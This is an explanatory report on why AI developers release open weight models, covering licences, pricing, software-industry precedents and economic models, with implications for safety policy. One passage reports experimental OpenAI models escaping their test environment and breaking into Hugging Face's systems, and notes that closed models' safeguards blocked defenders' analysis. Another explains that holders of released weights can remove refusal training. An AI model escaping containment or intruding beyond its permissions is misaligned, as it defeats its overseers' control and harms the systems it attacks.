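# Commercial incentives behind open weight AI releases and what they imply for safety policy

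## What is an open weight model, and what does a developer give up by releasing one?

An open weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, which are enough to run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, while the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba release open weight versions of their Kimi and Qwen models.

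Releasing model weights is an older practice than withholding them. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, starts its history with AlexNet, an image recognition model released with its weights in 2012. OpenAI published GPT-1's weights in 2018. The next year it withheld GPT-2's, citing concerns that included spam and offensive output, but released them nine months later. Withholding weights became common once companies saw how much money they could earn by keeping a model scarce. By 2026 the best American models were all closed, and most of the strongest open ones came from China.

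### Weights, training and running a model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, turns the tokens into numbers and puts those numbers through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the multipliers in that chain. The calculation produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

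Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Computers then work through an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust every weight slightly to improve the prediction. Later training on worked examples and scored answers turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some harmful requests. The result is a file of numbers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each.

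The developer pays a large sum once to train the model. Running the finished model uses a little computing time and electricity for every token. Anyone who obtains the file pays only to run the model.

### From paid access to full open source

Paid access gives the customer answers and never the weights. Anthropic sells its Claude Fable models this way.

A restricted licence lets people download the weights but limits what they can do with them. It may bar commercial use, for example, or require large companies to negotiate first. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, has commercial restrictions of this sort, and Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3.

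The permissive licences, chiefly MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. They let anyone use, change and resell the work, even in competition with its maker, and require little more than keeping the original notices. Apache 2.0 also spells out patent rights. Alibaba released a much smaller version of Qwen 3.8-Max, with 27 billion weights, under Apache. A licence's name can be misleading. Moonshot called K2's licence a form of MIT, but RedMonk does not count K2 as open source.

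The definition of open source in Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) requires the training code as well as the weights, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard. Researchers have used its data and its saved intermediate versions to add new information during training and observe the model retain or lose it, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with the account of the training data that the definition requires.

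The missing data matter a great deal for science but less for commerce, because a rival who wants to sell access to a model needs only the weights and a licence that allows it. Even the licence may be weaker than it looks, because the usual open source licences rest on copyright and, as RedMonk points out, courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights at all.

### How closed developers earn money

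A closed developer sells one model in several ways. Software companies that build the model into their own products pay usage fees per million tokens. Individuals and offices pay subscriptions for a chatbot or a coding tool. Some customers also pay to have the model trained further on their own material. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Menlo Ventures (2026) estimated that business spending on AI deployment had reached an annual rate of $177 billion in September 2026, with 69% of it going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Menlo is a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic.

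Releasing a model's weights reduces the developer's usage fees more than its other income, because other firms can then host the model, meaning they run it on their own computers and sell access to it. Suppose a developer has spent F on training and sells q tokens at a price of p each, when each token costs c to compute. The developer recovers its training costs if (p − c) × q is at least F. If it releases the weights under a permissive licence, any firm with enough chips can offer the identical model without having to recover F. These firms undercut one another until p is close to c, and the developer's margin shrinks towards zero however many tokens people use. The developer can still host its own model, but it earns roughly what any other efficient host would.

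Prices fit this account. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, from May to September 2025. They found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones (Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). By September 2026 Menlo's averages were about $0.70 and $0.13, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo study (岳 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Openness probably does not explain the whole gap, since closed models are stronger on average and buyers pay for that too. Not every open model is cheap, either. RedMonk puts Kimi K3 at about half the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and in August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek at least doubled its list price for output, the first such rise Mozilla records for an open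 model.

Subscription revenue holds up better after a release. Few people own a machine that could run K3, and subscribers pay for a finished product as well as the model. Companies that have built their systems around a closed model also face switching costs, as Nagle concedes. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on the tooling, not the models' ability. But releasing a model gives rivals the main component of a competing product. Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, built on a Chinese open model.

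A developer that releases its weights can easily lose the business of customizing the model, because customers can do the extra training themselves or hire anyone to do it. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's survey trained models further in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners. One such partner is Fireworks, an American hosting company. It announced in November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customized models, according to *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026). Unless the licence requires payment, the developer of the underlying weights may earn nothing from this work.

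### What release changes for safety

When a developer keeps a model closed, every request passes through its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. If it releases the weights, it loses these powers over copies on other people's machines. A developer can later release a model it first withheld, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after nine months, but it cannot undo a release, because taking down the download page leaves existing copies in place.

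Release also weakens safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters are usually separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, so a person who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. The trained tendency to decline harmful requests is part of the weights and comes with the model, but the new holder can remove it with further training, just as they can use further training to adapt the model to a hospital's records. A developer may be able to make this removal harder, but it will not see when it happens.

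Developers disagree about how much harm follows from releasing weights, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. Hrant Kostanyan, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), accepts that nobody can recall released weights, but argues that the proper test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open weight models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says its main concern is the absence of guardrails. RedMonk believes the company is sincere but also sees a commercial incentive.

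Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the safeguards blocked the work because it resembled hacking, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open weight model. Kostanyan takes this as evidence that restrictions handicap defenders, and in this case they did. The incident is weaker evidence that open release is safe, since an attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 just as easily.

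### The market in late 2026

Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some fashion. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the maker of GLM, release large models that compete with the best closed ones. American companies mostly release smaller models, such as Google's Gemma, IBM's Granite and OpenAI's gpt-oss, that customers can run on their own hardware, though Nvidia's Nemotron is one exception. On 1 September, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability tests, were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla cites an estimate that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average.

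Estimates of how much people use open models depend heavily on what one counts. Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of these statistics, calls them all "incredibly imprecise".

Download counts are the oldest measure of open model use. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). But a hobbyist who tries a model once adds as much to its download count as a hosting company that serves a million customers from a single copy. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) treats downloads as proof of developers' interest and uses other evidence for production use. Surveys of developers have a similar limit. In Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, but these figures give little indication of how much work each kind does.

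Traffic through routing services is a closer measure of actual use. Eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August had open weights. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, publishes the shares on its own routing service, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) and heise online (2026) report its later figures. Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, runs a comparable index covering more than 10,000 organizations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The Databricks shares below come from *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026), and Menlo's estimates for American enterprises appear beside them.

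| Source of the data | Date | Open weight share of tokens | Open weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's routing service (Vercel) | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel's routing service (Vercel) | July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Vercel's routing service (Vaughan-Nichols) | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel's routing service (heise online) | October 2026 | over 70% | – |
| Databricks customers (Blake) | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
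| Databricks customers (Blake) | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |
| Menlo, US enterprises (岳) | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| Menlo, US enterprises (岳) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The growth is real, but the levels on any one routing service are a poor guide to the whole market. People who choose such a service want to be able to swap models, as Nagle says of OpenRouter, so they are more likely than most to try open ones. A single cheap model can also move the totals, as when DeepSeek went from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to second place in July. The services are also small. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter carried 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 30 trillion a day, which is less than Fireworks alone reports for customized models.

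Open models look weakest when measured by enterprise spending. In Menlo's figures, their share of tokens rose while their share of spending fell. The price gap is enough to explain the difference, since 19% of tokens at $0.13 per million, against 81% at $0.70 for closed models, comes to about 4% of spending. Menlo puts open model use at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million, that would bring all developers and hosts combined roughly $4.5 billion a year, before computing costs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took $122.7 billion in enterprise deployment spending. The comparison may understate the use of open models, because a company that runs one on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. Of the money American enterprises spend on open models, 89% goes to Chinese ones.

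A developer that releases its weights gives competitors a product that was expensive to build, earns at most a profit margin from hosting it, and cannot reverse the decision. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Yet companies keep releasing weights, and some release models close to the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached. The practical questions for safety policy are whether outsiders can foresee which models developers will release and when, and whether governments can influence the decision before release.

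## Why do firms give away technology they paid to develop?

Companies gave away expensive software for decades before they gave away AI models. IBM paid programmers to improve Linux, a free operating system that it did not own. Google let phone makers use Android, its operating system for phones, without charge. Both are open source software, which anyone may read, change and redistribute. A company that opens its code gives up licence fees, so a commercial explanation has to identify a gain or saving that outweighs them. Economists and strategists have proposed several explanations, with different implications for which firms will release their technology and what those firms will keep private.

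### Cheap complements

Two products are complements when people want more of one as the other gets cheaper. Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur and former Microsoft employee, used this idea in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) to explain why companies support open source. Cheaper flights to Miami fill hotel rooms there, so hotel owners want flights to cost as little as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, which buyers pay when many sellers offer indistinguishable goods. Spolsky advised companies to push the price of their complements down to that level.

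Microsoft sold more copies of its operating system by helping to make personal computers cheap. It licensed the system to IBM but kept the right to license it to others, and soon Compaq and many other firms were selling near-identical machines at thin margins. IBM later used the same strategy. By 2002 it was becoming a consulting business, and consultants get more work when the business software they install is cheap.

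*Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006) models the mechanism. A platform is a product that other firms build on, as application makers build on an operating system. If the platform's price is P and an application's price is p, the application sells q = a − bp − dP units, where a is the demand when both products are free, and b and d are how much sales fall for each unit increase in p and P, respectively. If the application maker has no production costs and pays the platform's owner no fee, its most profitable price is (a − dP)/(2b) and its profit is (a − dP)²/(4b).

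For example, suppose a is 100, b is 1 and d is 0.5. When the platform costs 40, the application maker charges 40, sells 40 units and earns 1,600. When the platform is free, the application maker charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500, though its own product has not changed. Economides and Katsamakas suggest that this effect gave IBM a strong incentive to promote Linux, because IBM sold proprietary applications for it.

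A firm with this motive should already sell the complement in large volume. It should keep the complement closed and release the other product on generous terms, since any restriction reduces use. It should also welcome competitors distributing the free product, because their customers need the complement too.

The weakness of this explanation is that almost every product has some complement, so an observer can nearly always find a motive afterwards. Spolsky names consulting as IBM's complement, while Economides and Katsamakas name applications. Spolsky also had trouble explaining Netscape, which gave away its web browser to sell server software and released the browser's code in 1998. Microsoft's browser was already free by then, and Spolsky concedes that Netscape's managers may have just gone along with their programmers. Sun Microsystems fits the explanation even less well. It made its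 money from hardware, yet it promoted Java, which lets a program run on anyone's hardware and so makes hardware easier to replace. The explanation helps with prediction only when one can estimate the gain and compare it with the fees the firm gives up.

### When a release pays

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole give two conditions for a firm to release technology it could sell. The firm must expect the release to raise its profit on a complementary product, and that increase must exceed the profit it could have made by selling the technology. If the release expands the complement's market by ΔM, and the firm holds a share s of that market and earns a margin m on each sale, the firm gains when s × m × ΔM is greater than the profit it gives up.

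In a hypothetical example, an AI model could earn its developer 200 in fees. Releasing it for free would enlarge the market for a complement, such as computing, from 1,000 to 1,500, and sellers of the complement keep 60% of their sales as profit.

| Developer's share of the complement market | Fees it could earn from the model | Extra profit on the complement after release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
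| 70% | 200 | 210 | Release |
| 10% | 200 | 30 | Sell access |
| 10% | 20 | 30 | Release |

At fees of 200, the developer needs two thirds of the complement market before release pays. In the last row, the developer has a weak model and little to lose, so a small gain is enough to justify release. This is why Lerner and Tirole expect the temptation to release to be strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the market for that product, or that has fallen behind the leader and is close to dropping out.

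The table holds the developer's share constant, but a small drop in that share can reverse the decision. The firm with a 70% share earns 420 from the complement before the release. To make up for the lost fees, it must earn 620 afterwards, which requires 68.9% of the enlarged market. If free access to the model helps competitors take more than about 1.1 percentage points from its share, the firm would have earned more by selling access.

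Training costs do not appear in the comparison because the developer has already spent the money, but they do matter when it decides whether to train another model. Suppose the next model costs 150 to train. The 70% firm comes out 60 ahead if it trains and releases the model itself, but 210 ahead if another company does so. Every seller of the complement would rather let someone else pay. Lerner and Tirole therefore expect companies to spend little on open source projects unless the beneficiaries organize and share the cost.

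### Owning what imitators lack

Economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 article, asks why inventors so often lose the profits to imitators. Part of the answer is appropriability, meaning how much of an invention's value its inventor can keep rather than lose to imitators and users. Appropriability is tight for Coca-Cola's formula, which the company can keep secret, and loose for a mathematical procedure that anyone who sees it can copy. Teece thought tight cases were rare.

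The rest of the answer is complementary assets, which are the factories, sales staff, repair services and other things an invention needs to reach customers. A company can easily hire or buy generic assets, such as general-purpose machinery. Specialized assets fit a particular invention, take time to build and may have only a few owners. When an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit can go to whoever owns the specialized assets.

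A company can invent a product and still lose the market to competitors, as the British company EMI did with the CAT scanner. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the scanner and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1979. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, but hospitals needed training and repair services that it could not provide, and competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric and Technicare already had service networks and good reputations among hospitals. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and left the business a few years later.

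Teece wrote about firms that lost control of their technology against their will. Fosfuri, Giarratana and Luzzi (2008), in *The Penguin Has Entered the Building*, reversed the argument, reasoning that a firm can safely let imitators copy its software if they lack the other assets they need. They searched the trade press for open source products that companies announced between 1995 and 2003, and found 877 operating system releases by 320 firms and 360 application releases by 213 firms. They then compared each firm's number of releases with the patents and trademarks it held before its first release, using similar firms with no releases to correct for selection.

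For operating systems, doubling a firm's software patents from the average was associated with 47% more open-source releases. Doubling its hardware trademarks was associated with 16% more, and doubling its software trademarks with 11% fewer. A hardware brand helps a company sell the machines that free software runs on, whereas free software can devalue a software brand. Patents may let a firm charge for related technology, steer an open project or deter lawsuits.

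These results are better evidence than a list of famous cases, and they hold without IBM, Sun and Hewlett-Packard. They are still correlations, and one prediction failed, because firms with more hardware patents released fewer open operating systems. Most of the products also contained Linux code, whose licence already required openness, and the data do not distinguish firms that wrote new software from firms that packaged existing code. The study is therefore clearer about which firms did business with open source than about which firms gave away software they had spent heavily to develop.

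In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to AI. They expected neither secrecy nor intellectual property law to keep competitors out for long. They thought the leading firms were protected by computing power and by training data that others could not get. Early success would then bring further assets: expertise in safety and governance, influence over the benchmarks that buyers consult, and records of how people use a model, which help improve the next one. They predicted a concentrated market in which newcomers mostly built applications on other firms' models. They thought the best hope for openness was a "rogue" technology giant, such as Meta, that released models to help its other businesses, recruit researchers or improve its reputation.

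By late 2026 this forecast was about half right. Three companies still received most enterprise spending on AI, but several newer ones had trained models only months behind theirs. The need for computing and data had not shut out entrants as much as Azoulay and colleagues expected. Their list is still a good guide to what a developer keeps when it releases weights. The developer keeps its chips and private data, but it doesn't get usage records from people who run the model elsewhere.

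### Selling services around a free product

Free software still costs money to install, adapt and keep running, and a company can charge for that work. Red Hat sold support for Linux, which it had not invented, and investors valued the company at $17 billion in December 1999, though its value later fell substantially. Hewlett-Packard released some of its own code to help programmers adapt Linux to its machines, and planned to sell related consulting. Lerner and Tirole compare this to giving away a razor to sell the blades.

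A service is a complement too, so the same arithmetic applies. A chip maker gains when any company runs a free model on its chips, but a developer that hopes to earn money from hosting the model loses a sale each time a customer picks another host. One can therefore tell the two motives apart from the licence, because a chip maker has reason to let everyone host the model, while a service seller has reason to charge or exclude large hosts. One would also expect a service seller to employ many engineers who work directly with customers, and its product to be hard for customers to run themselves.

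The developer may not be the one that sells the service. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026) reports that, with the free database MySQL, money that companies had once paid Oracle for licences moved to managed services such as Amazon's. Customers paid Amazon to run software that they could have downloaded for free.

### Building a platform or a standard

Some companies release technology so that other firms will build on it. Gee, who writes a newsletter on markets, describes Android as a defence of Google's search business. The iPhone had put Apple between Google and people who searched on their phones. Google had to pay Apple to remain the default search engine, and Apple could raise the price. Google therefore gave Android to phone makers and shared advertising revenue with the phone makers and network operators that adopted it. Google was in effect paying them to use Android,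 which no seller of a competing system could easily match.

The computer maker DEC had a similar aim in the 1980s when it funded the X Window System, free software for displaying graphics on workstations. According to the programmer Eric Raymond, quoted in the essay *Laws of Tech*, DEC feared that Sun's graphics system would become the standard and give Sun a hold on the market. With a free standard in place, companies competed on hardware, where DEC was strong.

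*Innovation, Openness & Platform Control* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2016) formally models a trade-off for platform owners. Opening a platform gives outside developers more to build with but reduces what the owner can charge for access. Open source has a further advantage, which Lerner and Tirole call the alumni effect. Universities can teach with free code, so programmers already know it when they start work.

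Openness alone may not be enough to win a market. Economides and Katsamakas find that an open platform attracts a wider variety of applications, but a proprietary competitor usually ends up with more of the market and more profit, even if the open platform is free. The owner of a proprietary platform can coordinate what it charges users and application developers, and subsidize whichever group needs it, while nobody sets prices for a free platform. This fits the long dominance of Windows over Linux on personal computers. Android, with a rich sponsor that could pay for adoption, did better.

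A company with a platform motive should spend heavily on documentation, tools and compatibility as well as on the technology, and may pay others to adopt it. It should release early, before the market settles on a competitor. It should also keep control of something scarce that the platform leads people to, as Google kept search.

### Sharing part of the work

Firms can release part of a technology and keep the rest private. Joachim Henkel surveyed companies that used embedded Linux, the versions of Linux built into devices, and received 268 valid responses. Linux's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes, but companies have ways to delay or limit this. Henkel's *Patterns of Free Revealing* reports that the companies surveyed revealed 49% of their code on average. His *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) shows that they contributed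 much of this code without any obligation, and that other firms gave them informal development help in return.

Customers can also demand openness. An operating system controls a computer component through a program called a driver, and component makers had long kept their drivers' source code closed. As Linux spread, customers began to expect access to that code, according to Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014). Component makers responded and began to compete partly on openness.

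Choosing what to reveal is the hard part. In a model by Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, a firm that opens one module of its software lets users improve that module but also creates a free competitor to it. One would expect a firm that reveals selectively to release the parts that benefit from outside attention and withhold the part that customers pay for. In AI, the withheld part might be the training data or the largest version of a model. Alibaba's split terms for Qwen 3.8-Max follow this pattern.

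Companies benefit from sharing technology partly because they learn from it. In a 2018 article, *Learning by Contributing*, Frank Nagle found that companies which contributed to open source software got up to twice as much productive value from using it as companies that only used it. Their programmers received corrections from other expert users and came to understand the software better. A company learns very little by just putting a file online, so one that releases for this reason should assign staff to answer users and change its later versions in response.

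Competitors sometimes share technology for decades. Robert Allen's *Collective Invention* (1983) describes ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England between the 1850s and the 1870s. They found that taller blast furnaces and hotter air reduced the fuel needed per ton of iron. A firm that built a new furnace told its competitors about the design and results, in conversation and at meetings of engineers, and the next firm to build one improved on it slightly. None needed a separate research budget, because they learned from furnaces they were building anyway. Many also owned local ore, which became more valuable as the district's furnaces improved.

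*The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* (Henkel, 2004) describes conditions under which it makes sense for competitors to share technology. Two competing firms need the same two technologies, but each depends more heavily on a different one. Both can make better products and higher profits by revealing their improvements than by keeping them secret, and in some cases they will reveal them voluntarily. If this motive lies behind open weight models, we would expect developers of similar strength to publish their methods in detail and use one another's results. We would also expect less sharing when one developer pulls far ahead and has less to learn from the others.

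### Why firms withdraw openness

MongoDB and Elastic both built large businesses on open source software and later restricted its licence. In October 2018 MongoDB, which makes a database, adopted a licence that requires anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code of the entire service, including the programs that manage it. Several cloud companies had been selling MongoDB's software to their customers, but few cloud companies would accept the new terms. Three months later, Amazon launched a competing database that worked with programs written for MongoDB.

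Elastic first released its search software, Elasticsearch, in 2010, and Amazon began selling a hosted version in 2015. In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions would no longer carry the permissive Apache licence. Amazon took the last Apache-licensed version, renamed it OpenSearch and kept developing it. Elastic added an open source licence again in 2024, but chose one that requires companies offering a modified version as an online service to share their changes.

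The same calculation can explain both the release and the reversal. A young company has few customers who would pay fees and needs people to try its product, so it gives up little revenue by being open. Success raises the fees it could charge, but it also attracts cloud companies, which own the specialized assets in Teece's sense: data centres, sales staff and existing contracts with most large businesses. As these companies take over the hosting, the developer's share of the complement shrinks while the fees it gives up keep growing. Lerner and Tirole warned in 2002 that a participant could "hijack" an open project by building a valuable proprietary layer on top of it.

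The same pattern appears outside software. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*, put the game's core rules under an open licence so that other publishers would write for its system and players would buy its rulebooks. The plan worked, but in November 2022 the company tried to replace the licence with a more restrictive one. *Laws of Tech* argues that the attempt was attractive only because the game had become so successful. A group of publishers said they would defend the old licence in court and write one of their own, and Wizards backed down.

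Some companies offer both free and paid licences from the beginning. Oracle's database Berkeley DB is free to anyone who publishes the source code of the application they distribute with it, and Oracle sells a licence to those who want to keep their code private. An AI developer can do something similar by letting most people use the weights freely and making large hosts negotiate. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, as MongoDB and Elastic had tightened theirs, but in far less time.

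### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Linux improves because its users send in changes and its maintainers add the good ones to the next version. This works only when people can divide a program into parts and work on them separately. Netscape's browser code was so tangled that outside developers made only about two dozen contributions in the first year after its release. The weights of a language model are harder still to divide. A user can train a copy to write better legal contracts, but the developer has no simple way to add that improvement to the original. The developer can still gain from what people build around the model, such as software that runs it faster, and from the methods they publish. But the saving in development costs, which is a major reason to open ordinary software, is much smaller for weights.

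A second difference between open source software and open weight AI is cost. Lerner and Tirole doubted that open source methods would spread to industries that need large teams and a lot of capital, because a volunteer programmer needs only a computer they already own. Each new generation of AI models requires another large payment for training. *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* (Kelkar, 2026) discusses a proposal for researchers to build models together, which would need "people, data, and compute". Kelkar also recalls that AT&T licensed the Unix operating system to universities for $150 to $800 because it had no other plan for it. AT&T gave up very little, while the developer of a model near the frontier may give up billions in fees.

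Gee's answer to the objection about capital is that a single closed laboratory should be compared with a group of open ones, each of which tries different methods and publishes what it finds. Cleveland's ironmakers did something close to this, and such sharing could well speed up research. But it does not pay for training, so each laboratory still needs its own investor, parent company or government. Closed laboratories can also read the published results without contributing any.

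Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, expects openness to last because AI firms use it to compete for technological leadership. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but any one company could still stop, since a firm that wins the lead, or gives up on winning it, no longer has the same reason to release its models openly.

Hosting is the third difference, and it strengthens some of the explanations and weakens others. Elastic had five years before Amazon began to sell its software. A company that releases weights under a permissive licence may face competing hosts on the first day, because the file is already a finished product. Spolsky noted that software is hard to turn into a commodity because users get attached to details as small as a keyboard shortcut. Hosts of the same weights have no such protection from one another, so prices fall. This suits a company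 that sells chips or cloud computing, but a developer that hoped to earn its income from hosting fees has reason to restrict its licence much sooner than MongoDB did.

Ending open releases also has different effects for AI models than for other software. When Elastic changed its licence, Amazon could keep the last free version up to date by paying programmers. The last open version of an AI model stays available too, with whatever risks it carries, but it soon falls behind newer models. Anyone who wants an open successor near the frontier has to pay to train one.

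## What do economic models of AI say about who releases weights, and when?

The explanations borrowed from software list reasons why a release might be profitable. Since 2025, several economists have modelled the decision specifically for AI, assuming that a developer weighs the money it could earn now against what it expects to gain later. They disagree about which quantity determines the decision, and outsiders can observe only some of the quantities they propose.

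### Customers pay for the lead

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models release as a trade of immediate income for faster technical progress. A developer that releases its weights gives up fees, but outsiders' improvements to the model raise the profit on every product the developer builds with it.

The model contains many software producers, who differ in how much use they have for a language model. Each has a position x between 0 and 1 and earns

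profit = e^(−γx) × (q × k)^α − k − P

where q is the quality of the language model, k is the computing the producer spends on fitting it to its software, and P is the licence fee. Producers near 0 gain the most. The constant γ sets how fast the gain fades as x rises, and α is below 1, so extra computing brings diminishing returns. One technology company owns all producers from 0 to m, which makes m its size. It also owns model A. A weaker model, B, is open and free.

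A producer outside the company pays for A only if A earns it more than B would. The most it will pay turns out to be proportional to

q_A^(α/(1−α)) − q_B^(α/(1−α))

which is zero when the two models are equally good, however good that is. With Habibi's baseline α of 0.45 and an open model of quality 100, a lead of 50 is worth almost five times as much to a customer as a lead of 10.

The company then compares two values:

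value if open = profit of its own producers + δ × value if open next period

value if closed = profit of its own producers + licence fees + δ × the larger of the two values next period

Here δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Next period's quality is q + ψK_own + φK_outside if the model is open and only q + ψK_own if it is closed. K_own and K_outside are the amounts of computing that the company's own producers and outside producers use to work with the model, and ψ and φ are how much each unit improves quality. The value of staying closed includes an option, because only a closed developer can still change its decision next period.

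As q rises, the two values cross at most once. The company releases its model below the crossing point and keeps it closed above it. Habibi also shows that a company which plans to stay closed should charge less than the fee that would bring in the most money this period, because every customer who finds A too expensive goes to B and helps to improve it.

### Evidence on leads and closure

Habibi tested the link between lead and closure on 86 models from a catalogue kept at Stanford University. The measure of quality was MMLU, a test covering many subjects on which random guessing scores 25 out of 100. The regression was

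y = a + b × (Q − Q_open) + other factors

where y is 1 if the developer released the model and 0 if it did not, Q is the model's score, and Q_open is the score of the best open model at the time. The estimates of b lay between −0.010 and −0.011, so a 10-point lead goes with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release. Once the lead was in the equation, the model's own score made no difference. That is what one would expect if customers pay for the lead.

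For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to release a model's weights. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers with the same lead on the test, enough to offset a lead of about 21 test points. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 39 points. It also depends on Meta, which introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

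The regression has other weaknesses. MMLU scores exist for only some models, probably the better ones, and some of the scores are estimates. The regression treats each model as a separate decision, although a company often sets one policy for a whole family of models. MMLU scores are also capped at 100, so no model can lead an open model that scores 90 by more than 10 points.

The study's age is a bigger problem. It appeared in January 2025, and much of its other data dates from early 2024, so it predates the Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026. Those releases put many more strong open models on the market, from companies unlike those that dominated the Stanford catalogue.

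### Company size and the open ecosystem

Habibi's best-known prediction is that medium-sized companies release the most, which makes the curve an inverted U. The two ends of the curve follow from the value equations. A company with no software of its own (m = 0) gains nothing when outsiders improve its model, so it should sell access. A company that owns every producer (m = 1) has no outsiders to help it and no customers to charge, so releasing and selling access are equally good for it. For the sizes in between, Habibi solved the equations numerically and found that the largest lead at which the company would still release rises with m at first and then falls.

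A company's "size" means its share of all software that could use a language model, and by that measure even very large companies are medium-sized. Habibi found that Microsoft's patent applications on language generation touched 12% of the technical categories covered by all such applications, and IBM's touched 25%. Patents are an indirect guide, since they record where a company does research, not where it sells software. The regression can support only the rising half of the curve, because it shows three large companies releasing more than smaller ones but includes no company large enough to no longer need outside help.

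The prediction also depends on φ, the usefulness of outside work. If φ is low enough, the company keeps its model closed even when it is barely ahead. To test whether a release stimulates outside work, Habibi compared about 6,400 language model researchers with 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects, before and after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The researchers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rose by 40% to 140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method. Habibi is cautious about attributing the increase to LLaMA, because GPT-4 came out less than three weeks later and the field was busy that spring. Public contributions rose clearly only among academics. Even if LLaMA caused all of the increase, more activity would not necessarily give Meta a better model.

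The size of a company's lead also determines whether it benefits from a high φ. When Habibi lowered φ from 0.5 to 0.1, a company with a small lead became less valuable because it had relied on outside improvements. A company with a large lead became more valuable because model B now improved slowly and customers had to keep paying for model A. A leader would therefore profit from rules that hold back open models, while a company just ahead of the open competition would profit from investing in open models. Habibi connects this with large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases. The leader has this incentive whether or not its safety warnings are correct, and companies that depend on open models have the opposite incentive.

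### Estimating what openness is worth

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to measure how much of the benefit of openness comes immediately and how much comes later. They collected monthly Hugging Face figures on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. All 95 had downloadable weights, so the study is about how openly developers release models and includes no decisions to keep a model closed.

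Each model's openness score is the average of six ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for its weights, licence, information about training data, design documentation, ease of further training and ease of running. Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, scores 0.92, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.42.

In their model, developers first choose how open to be, and other companies and programmers then choose what to build on. The appeal of a model to one of these builders is

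appeal = A × q + B × O + G × (q × O) + H × p + other features + chance

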